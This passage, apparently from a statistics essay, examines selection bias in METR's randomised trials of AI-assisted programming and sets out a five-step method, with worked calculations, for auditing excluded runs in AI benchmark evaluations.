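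## Randomised trials of AI assistance and the tasks people leave out

Time horizons measure what AI models can do alone. METR has also run randomised trials of how much AI speeds up human programmers. In these trials, X is whether the programmer is allowed to use AI on a task, D is how long the task takes, and S is whether the programmer submits the task to the study. Programmers choose S before METR randomises X.

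### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 bug reports and feature requests from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

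In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools are long out of date, but its design matters for what followed.

Earlier field studies had counted commits or lines of code, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing the list of tasks before randomising them. The list was still a selected sample. For example, the researchers asked for tasks of at most two hours, so developers had to split longer ones or leave them out.

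### Work that developers kept back

METR began a second study in August 2025, this time paying developers $50 an hour. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools.

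| Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

When METR (2026) surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Other developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. A cut in the study's pay probably made both problems worse.

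METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, and very weak evidence of its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". Both new intervals include zero, so the case for a material speed-up depends heavily on what developers said about the missing work.

The change from +19% to −18% is also not a clean before-and-after comparison. Six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second figure, and the 10 who returned may have been choosier about which tasks they submitted.

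### Why the collider definition finds nothing wrong

This study fits Kenah's graph of a randomised trial, with C as the kind of task, including how well it suits AI. Whether a task is submitted (S) affects whether AI is used (X), because the coin flip decides AI use only for submitted tasks. Developers will probably use AI for the tasks they keep back.

As before, S is not a collider on the path X ← S ← C → D, so there is no selection bias under the structural definition. Restricting the analysis to submitted tasks helps because it blocks this path. If the analysis covered all the developers' work, the kind of task would confound the comparison between tasks done with and without AI.

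Under Kenah's definition, there is selection bias unless the analyst adjusts for C. The estimate is valid for the submitted tasks. But if the withheld tasks would have gained more from AI, the estimate has type 2 bias when applied to all of the developers' work.

If C includes everything that affects both submission and time, METR could reweight the results to represent all the developers' work. The developers' forecasts might serve as C, but METR would need forecasts for the withheld tasks too. Reweighting would also fail if developers never submitted tasks on which they expected to save 90% of their time, because no submitted task could represent them.

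Kenah points out that if a treatment has no effect, a trial will correctly find none without adjustment, whoever takes part. But this holds only if the treatment has no effect on any kind of task, as the tie between models F and N showed. The −4% among new developers could be an average of speed-ups and slowdowns, so it is not evidence that AI makes little difference to the withheld work.

### The direction of the error

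Suppose we measure the effect as the percentage change in average time. Then

change across all work = (1 − w) × change on submitted tasks + w × change on withheld tasks,

where w is the withheld tasks' share of the hours that all the work would take without AI. If AI saves more on the withheld tasks, the trial understates the speed-up.

METR argues that the bias is limited because the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but w is a share of hours, not of tasks. Suppose a developer submits nine tasks that each take two hours without AI, on which AI saves 4%, and keeps back one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. That one task accounts for more than half of the hours the developer would work without AI. Across all 10 tasks, AI cuts the time from 38 hours to 19.3, or by 49%.

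The estimated saving across all 10 tasks also depends on the type of average. The 2025 trial defined its effect as a ratio of average times but estimated it with a regression on the logarithm of time, which gives short and long tasks equal weight. Averaging the 10 tasks that way would give a saving of 23%. A trial of only the nine submitted tasks would find a saving of 4% with either average.

All this assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. In 2025 they were wrong about whether AI sped them up at all, but people can misjudge an average and still rank tasks correctly. A reanalysis of the second study, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers some support for the assumption. AI saved an estimated 12% of the time on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

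That supports METR's view of the direction, but the difference is small. If the withheld tasks made up half of all the work and also gained 12%, the overall speed-up would rise only from about 6% to 9%. The reanalysis also gets a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, with equal weight given to observed and missing tasks, but its author does not offer this as a best guess. The withheld tasks may well be more extreme than any that developers submitted, in which case the submitted tasks can't show how much AI would speed up the withheld ones.

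The withheld tasks may not all belong in the pool, however. Some developers told METR that they attempted different types of work once they had AI agents. A developer who uses AI to finish a 20-hour task in two hours has not saved 18 hours if they would never have done the task without it. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) therefore distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the change in the value of the work. These three can differ substantially. For work that developers would have done anyway, the trial's estimate may be more accurate than the 10-task example suggests.

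The selection can also make the measured saving fall even as AI improves on every task. Suppose developers leave out any task on which AI would save more than half the time, and every task takes the same time without AI. In the first year, AI saves 10% on eight tasks and 40% on two, so developers submit all 10 and the trial measures a saving of 16%. In the second year, AI saves 15% on the eight and 70% on the two. The true saving is now 26%, but developers submit only the eight, so the trial measures 15%.

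### Tasks abandoned after the coin flip

Some developers in the second study were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI. One finished none of those tasks, which leaves nothing to compare with that developer's AI-assisted work. This selection happens after randomisation, and the graph is different:

X → finished ← C → D.

Finishing is a collider if developers are also more likely to abandon long or tedious tasks. Analysing only finished tasks then produces selection bias under both the structural definition and Kenah's, unless the analyst adjusts for C.

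Suppose half of the tasks take two hours without AI and half take six, and AI cuts both times by 25%. The averages are three hours with AI and four without. If developers abandon half of the long tasks assigned to be done without AI, the average without AI falls to 3.33 hours, and AI seems to save only 10%. Comparing tasks of similar length would recover the 25%. The forecasts could help match tasks by length, because developers make them before the coin flip, so METR has them even for tasks that nobody finished.

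Kenah requires every stage of selection to be free of unmeasured bias, so correcting for abandoned tasks would not be enough if developers also left out tasks they never submitted. METR judged the abandoned tasks to be a less severe problem than the unsubmitted ones. It was also concerned that developers who ran several AI agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken. This measurement error would remain even if developers submitted and finished every task.

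### Giving everyone the same task

METR's update listed six options for future research. One was to assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have more reason to decline to take part. A second was to run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, which might persuade more people to comply. The other four were to study records of AI use, ask developers directly, test AI agents alone, and give everyone a fixed task.

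In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. METR said there were reasons to be sceptical of the size of this effect, and the 2025 trial had already shown how wrong such reports can be.

In November 2026, METR published a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked every participant to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. They randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

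In the pilot, participants could not hold back the tasks that AI would help with most, because there was only one task and METR chose it. Everyone also had a capable AI model, so nobody had to stay away because they refuse to work without AI. But the pilot therefore compares two models, while the earlier trials compared AI with no AI. Adding a group without AI would bring back the recruitment problem.

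The ratio also depends on the time limit. If people with Opus 4.6 had made no progress between hours six and eight, for instance, a six-hour trial would have found a speed-up of only 1.4.

A fixed task does not remove selection among participants. People who volunteer for a day of work on a training script may gain more or less from a newer model than other researchers would. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable with each other, but not with people who did not volunteer. Participants could also drop out after learning which model they had, and this would create the same collider as the abandoned tasks.

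The larger limitation is that one task can't show how the speed-up varies between tasks. More participants would make the estimate for this script more precise, but would provide no data on designing an experiment or deciding which idea to pursue. A script's running time is also easy to measure, so participants can quickly check whether a change the AI suggested worked. Much of AI research lacks a quick test like this, and the newer model's advantage there could be smaller or larger.

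*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, had every programmer write a web server in JavaScript and found that AI produced a 56% speed-up. Becker and colleagues at METR objected that such a basic task is unrepresentative of most software work and probably resembles much of the models' training data. METR had originally let developers choose their own tasks to avoid this problem. Its trial found a slowdown, but the participants and tools also differed, so the choice of task may explain only part of the contrast.

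Even a trial with many real tasks may not predict the next one well. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the 2025 result, assuming that effects vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, repeat trials could plausibly find anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase, even with no further progress in AI. The range is only as reliable as the assumption, but it is another reason not to attribute the whole change between METR's two studies to better models.

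Investigators could compromise by using many fixed tasks. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and list standardised task libraries among the emerging solutions. If investigators filled such a library with a random sample of tasks from real projects and assigned the tasks themselves, developers could not leave out the ones they expected AI to speed up. The investigators could also see how much the effect varied between tasks. They would still have to find people willing to do some of those tasks without AI.

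## How to audit a retained sample

Even an evaluation that uses randomly chosen tasks will lose some results to crashes, time limits and refusals. Before publishing a score, an evaluator can check how much those losses matter in five steps:

1. Name the eligible pool and the claim.
2. Log every exclusion, with its reason and timing.
3. Draw the causal graph and the SWIG.
4. Check the conditions that the reported measure needs.
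5. Repair the estimate, put bounds on it, or restate the claim.

Truong and Koyejo describe a "causal audit" of benchmarks that also begins with a graph, but they use it to predict how a model will perform in deployment. The five steps above check only whether the scored runs can stand in for the missing ones.

### Naming the pool and the claim

The claim comes first because it determines which results count as missing. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) likewise advise evaluators to choose what they want to establish before they analyse any logs. They list refusals scored as failures among the reasons a score can understate a model's capability. That makes sense if the claim is about what the model can do. But for a company that wants its invoices processed, a refusal is a failure because it leaves the work undone.

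A complete claim therefore specifies the models (with their scaffolds, prompts and time limits), the tasks, the measure, and how refusals, timeouts and rule-breaking are handled. An example is "Model A solves more of this list of 1,000 tasks than model B, with refusals counted as failures."

### Logging exclusions

For every excluded run, the evaluator should record the model, the task, the attempt, the reason for the exclusion, the stage at which it happened, and whether the person or program that excluded the run had access to the result. If the run produced a result, the evaluator should keep it even though it doesn't count towards the score.

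Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, excludes some runs by default. According to its *Handling Errors* documentation, it doesn't score runs that end in an error, but it does score runs in which the model refuses. The evaluator can choose to treat refusals as errors instead. A model that solves 60 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 20 will normally score 60% by default and 75% if refusals are treated as errors.

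The log should also record retries. Inspect can automatically retry a run that ends in an error, but UK AISI warns that this may distort the results if only certain inputs trigger the error, because those inputs get extra attempts. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, but half of the runs that would have failed crash before they finish. Of 100 runs, on average 50 succeed, 25 fail and 25 crash. Leaving out the crashes raises the measured success rate from 50% to 67%, and so does retrying until every run finishes. UK AISI advises evaluators to check whether retried runs have significantly different results from the rest.

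*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation that checks whether each run is valid before scoring it, so that a broken environment is not mistaken for agent behaviour. The checks cover hard errors, authentication failures and early refusals. The agent does not cause an authentication failure in the infrastructure, but it may cause an early refusal, so the log needs separate entries for the two.

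In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) removed incomplete runs from their example data and then checked that every combination of model and evaluation had the same number of runs. This is a useful first check, but two models can each lose 50 runs and still be left with different tasks if one loses easy tasks and the other hard ones.

### Testing the arrows in the graph

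Each reason in the log becomes a variable with an arrow into S, and the evaluator then adds whatever affects that reason. The graph can be wrong if the evaluator guesses at the arrows or leaves some out to get a clean result. This is a serious problem in medicine, where researchers often don't know why people declined to take part. Evaluators are better placed because they usually wrote the retention rule themselves and can test much of the rest of the graph.

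| Part of the graph | Test |
|---|---|
| The model affects retention | Compare the share of runs kept for each model on the same tasks |
| A task trait affects retention | Compare how common the trait is among kept tasks and in the pool |
| The result affects retention | Compare how often successes and failures survive, for the same model and similar tasks, using the results on file |
| An unmeasured trait affects both success and retention | Rerun some dropped tasks and compare them with kept tasks that have the same measured traits |

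The first test can't separate a direct effect of the model from one that works through the result. If reviewers tend to discard failures, they will discard more of the weaker model's runs even if they don't know which model produced them. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can give reviewers some transcripts with the pass or fail label switched and check whether they keep those transcripts as often as before. Switching the label is the intervention that defines S^d in the case-control condition, though an epidemiologist can't do the same with a patient's disease.

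None of these tests proves that an arrow is absent, since effects can cancel and samples can be small. With 50 reruns, the margin of error on a success rate is about 14 points, so an auditor could easily miss a 10-point difference between dropped and kept tasks. But if 20% of the runs are missing, a 10-point difference between the missing and kept runs changes the overall score by only two points.

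### Matching the condition to the measure

Kenah recommends checking exchangeability and the cohort condition first, and the case-control condition only if the cohort condition fails. But an evaluator who reports success rates needs the cohort condition, because the case-control condition alone preserves only the odds ratio.

| Reported figure | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Each model's success rate in the pool | The cohort condition, with some tasks of every kind kept |
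| Only the capability gap in the pool | The same, or, if both models kept the same tasks, an equal gap on kept and dropped tasks with the same traits |
| Only the odds ratio, for tasks with the same traits | Either of Kenah's conditions |
| The gap on the kept tasks alone | Both models kept the same tasks, and no scored result affected which ones |

A check for colliders can't replace these conditions. In the earlier calculations, keeping mostly hard tasks distorted the gap even though S was not a collider. When one provider cut off its model's hard runs, S was a collider, but adjusting for difficulty was enough to correct the gap.

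### Negative controls

Epidemiologists also look for selection bias with negative control outcomes, which are outcomes that the exposure can't affect. In *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies*, Gkatzionis, Davey Smith and Tilling add that selection should bias the analysis of the control if and only if it biases the original analysis. An association between the exposure and the control then suggests that the original analysis is biased by selection.

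Researchers tried this on UK Biobank data, using genetic variants as stand-ins for traits such as education. Education can't change a person's sex, yet the variants for education were associated with sex among the volunteers (p = 0.014). Four analyses, all with education as the exposure, gave clearly different results after weighting for who had volunteered.

In an AI evaluation, the control could be a third model's results on the same tasks, recorded in advance so that they can't depend on whether the evaluator is scoring A or B. The evaluator compares the third model's success rate on the tasks behind A's kept runs with its rate on the tasks behind B's. In the example of the provider that cut off 60% of its model's hard runs, suppose the third model also solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. It would score 72.9% on the tasks behind that provider's kept runs and 60% on the tasks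 behind the other model's. The 12.9-point difference equals the false gap between the two models.

Gkatzionis, Davey Smith and Tilling point out that this control misses distortions from effect modification, because the exposure does not affect the control and so there is no effect to vary. If the evaluator keeps mostly hard tasks for both models, the third model's score is the same on both sets, even if the gap between A and B is wrong. Comparing the kept tasks with the whole pool partly addresses this problem. The third model would score 42% on the kept tasks and 60% on the pool, so the evaluator would know that the kept tasks were harder. That would change the gap only if the gap varies with difficulty.

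As another control, the evaluator can enter the same model twice under different names. Any gap beyond chance must then come from how the evaluator runs, keeps or scores the results. This check would have exposed the reused filter run in the earlier calculation, which put model F 37.5 points behind its own copy. It would not expose a time limit that penalises slower models, because both copies work at the same speed.

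### Reweighting the kept tasks

If the cohort condition holds given difficulty, the evaluator can correct the scores by inverse probability weighting, which gives each kept task a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being kept. In the calculation where the evaluator kept 20% of 500 easy tasks and 80% of 500 hard ones, each kept easy task gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each kept hard task gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25.

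| | Kept | Weight | A solves | A, weighted | B solves | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 5 | 95 | 475 | 90 | 450 |
| Hard | 400 | 1.25 | 200 | 250 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | | 295 | 725 | 170 | 550 |

The weights add up to 1,000, so the corrected success rates are 0.725 and 0.55, the same as in the full pool. The gap falls from 25 points back to 17.5.

Weighting the sample by difficulty works only if the kept tasks resemble the dropped tasks at each difficulty level. For instance, if the evaluator kept only the shortest hard tasks, the weighted sample would match the pool's difficulty but still lack the longer hard tasks.

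Weighting usually reduces precision. Truong and Koyejo measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the table it is 1,000² / 3,125 = 320, so the 500 tasks give roughly as much precision as 320 equally weighted ones. This figure is only a guide because it doesn't account for how much each model's results vary within a difficulty level.

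The effective sample size falls sharply when the evaluator keeps very few tasks of some kind. With only five easy tasks and the same 400 hard ones, each easy task would need a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be about 20. Evaluators can cap extreme weights, but this brings back some of the bias. Capping weights at 20 would put A's expected score at 57.5% instead of 72.5%.

If the evaluator kept no easy tasks, reweighting cannot correct the sample. A leads by 30 points on the hard half of the pool, but its lead on the easy half could be from −100 to 100 points, so its overall lead could be from −35 to 65. The evaluator would have to run some easy tasks or limit the claim to hard tasks.

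### Rerunning some of the dropped tasks

Reweighting depends on measured traits, but a random sample of the dropped tasks also reflects unmeasured ones. Evaluators can often draw such a sample, fix whatever caused the crashes, and rerun the tasks. Epidemiologists can rarely do the same with people who have left a study.

Suppose two models ran 1,000 tasks. A scored 70% on the 800 runs that survived, and B scored 60% on 950. The evaluator reruns a random 50 of A's 200 missing tasks and all 50 of B's, and A solves 20 while B solves 25. The estimates for the full pool are

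A: 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.64
B: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.595.

A's lead falls from 10 points to 4.5. The margin of error on A's 40% is about 14 points, but the missing tasks are only a fifth of the pool, so it adds less than three points of uncertainty to A's overall score.

The tasks to rerun have to be chosen at random, because choosing the ones that are easiest to repair would be another selection. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing transcripts for close reading both at random and strategically, for example by picking runs that hit a token limit. Strategic choices are useful for finding out why runs went missing, but they can't show how often the missing runs would have succeeded.

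Rerunning only the dropped tasks also fails if the original results affected which tasks were dropped. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the evaluator drops the 50 it fails. On a second attempt, the model solves about 25 of those 50. Adding these to the 50 original successes gives a success rate of about 75%, although the true rate is 50%. The evaluator should instead rerun a random sample of all 100 tasks and use only the new results.

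The developer may also have updated the model since the first runs. Truong and Koyejo warn that reweighting can't recover a score once the model's behaviour has changed. An evaluator can check for this by rerunning some of the kept tasks as well. If A now solves 80% of them instead of 70%, the evaluator shouldn't use its reruns to fill gaps in the old data.

When reruns are expensive, predictions can make an estimate from a small number of them more precise. The doubly robust estimator, which Truong and Koyejo recommend for benchmarks, starts with a statistical model's predictions and corrects them with actual results. Suppose the predicted success rate is 55% for all 200 of A's missing tasks and 52% for the 50 that the evaluator reran. A solved 40% of those 50, so the predictions were 12 points too high, and the corrected estimate for the 200 is 43%. The estimate is reliable in large samples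 if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. With a random sample, the evaluator knows the probabilities, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

### Bounds without assumptions about the missing runs

If nobody can rerun the tasks, the evaluator can still work out how far off the scores could be. A model's success rate is lowest if every missing run would have failed and highest if every one would have succeeded:

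lowest rate = observed rate × share kept
highest rate = observed rate × share kept + share missing.

| | Share kept | Observed rate | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| B | 95% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The gap in the pool therefore lies between 0.56 − 0.62 = −0.06 and 0.76 − 0.57 = 0.19, so A's observed lead of 10 points is not enough to determine which model is better. The range is 25 points wide, the sum of the two missing shares, 20% and 5%. To guarantee a lead for A at the same observed rates, the sample would have had to retain at least 89% of A's runs.

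In *SelectionBias*, a paper on their software for calculating bounds, Zetterstrom and Waernbaum (2023) call these bounds assumption-free because they are calculated from only the data and the share selected. The bounds still require a fair comparison in the pool, which running both models on every task provides.

Such bounds can be too wide to be useful, especially for ratios of rare outcomes. The guide to the *SelectionBias* software has an example with simulated data on Zika virus and microcephaly (an abnormally small head at birth), in which the bounds on the risk ratio run from 0 to 454. This also happens on very hard benchmarks. If A scores 2% and B scores 1%, each on the 90% of its runs that were retained, the true ratio of A's score to B's could be anywhere from 0.17 to 13.

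### Tighter bounds

To narrow the range, the evaluator has to assume something about the missing runs. In *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, Smith and VanderWeele assume that some unmeasured trait, U, fully accounts for any difference in success between kept and dropped runs of the same model. For each model, the analyst then proposes two ratios:

- a is the model's success rate at the most favourable value of U, divided by its rate at the least favourable value.
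- b is the largest factor by which any value of U is more common among kept runs than dropped ones. For the model whose score may be too low, it compares dropped runs with kept ones instead.

Each model's a and b combine into a bias factor, ab / (a + b − 1). The observed ratio of success rates is at most the true ratio multiplied by both models' bias factors.

Smith and VanderWeele apply this to a Brazilian study that found an odds ratio of 73.1 for the association between Zika infection and microcephaly. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. If poor access to medical care doubled the risk of microcephaly, and the values of b were 1.7 and 1.5, the combined factor would be 1.51, and the odds ratio could be as low as 48.4. For selection bias to explain the whole association, all four ratios would have to be about 16.6, which is implausible.

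A's lead over B looks much more fragile. The observed ratio is only 0.70/0.60 = 1.17, and four ratios of about 1.37 would be enough to explain it. But this calculation takes no account of how few runs are missing. Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2025), in *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias*, use the same ratios together with the share kept:

lowest rate = observed rate × (share kept + share missing / factor)
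highest rate = observed rate × (share kept + share missing × factor),

where the success rate among the missing runs can't exceed 100%. They prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning that no tighter ones are possible from the same information.

If all the ratios are 2, each factor is 4/3. A's success rate is then between 0.665 and 0.747, and B's is between 0.593 and 0.61, so A leads by 5.5 to 15.4 percentage points. The lead could disappear only if the ratios all reached about 4.1. In simulations where 80% of the population was selected, Zetterstrom and colleagues found that their bounds on the risk ratio were typically about a fifth as far from the truth as Smith and VanderWeele's, measured on a logarithmic scale.

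Knowing the direction of the selection also helps. If both models' missing runs would have done no better than their kept ones, neither observed rate is too low. This assumption alone puts A's lead between −4 and 13 points. With all the ratios also at 2, the range narrows to between 6.5 and 10.8 points.

Defending the assumptions is the difficult part. Zetterstrom and colleagues call the assumption about U strong and urge caution. If a developer gets failed runs removed by contesting them, the result itself affects retention, so no task trait can satisfy that assumption. They also warn that when there are many reasons for exclusion, the ratios can become so large that the bounds are too wide to be informative.

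Ratios that would be extraordinary in medicine may be common in AI evaluation. In the difficulty example, B solved easy tasks 4.5 times as often as hard ones. If a model always solves some tasks and never solves others, a has no upper limit. But as a grows, the bias factor approaches b, so the bounds can still be useful if the kept and dropped tasks are similar. Zetterstrom and colleagues suggest calculating the ratios for a measured variable to get a plausible range. An evaluator could do this with difficulty or task length, then consider whether an unmeasured trait is likely to matter more.

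### Restating the claim

An evaluator who can neither repair the estimate nor defend narrow bounds can only make a smaller claim. For A and B, that claim could be about the gap on the tasks where both runs survived, which make up between 75% and 80% of the pool. The smaller claim is safe only if no scored result influenced the exclusions. Saying that A leads by 10 points "on the completed runs" isn't enough, because readers may assume that both models completed the same tasks.

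The description of a score needs to match the tasks it covers, even when few results are missing. OpenAI's score for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified is correct for the 477 tasks it covers. To make a claim about all 500, an evaluator would need to rerun the missing 23, justify an adjustment, or give the full range of possible scores.
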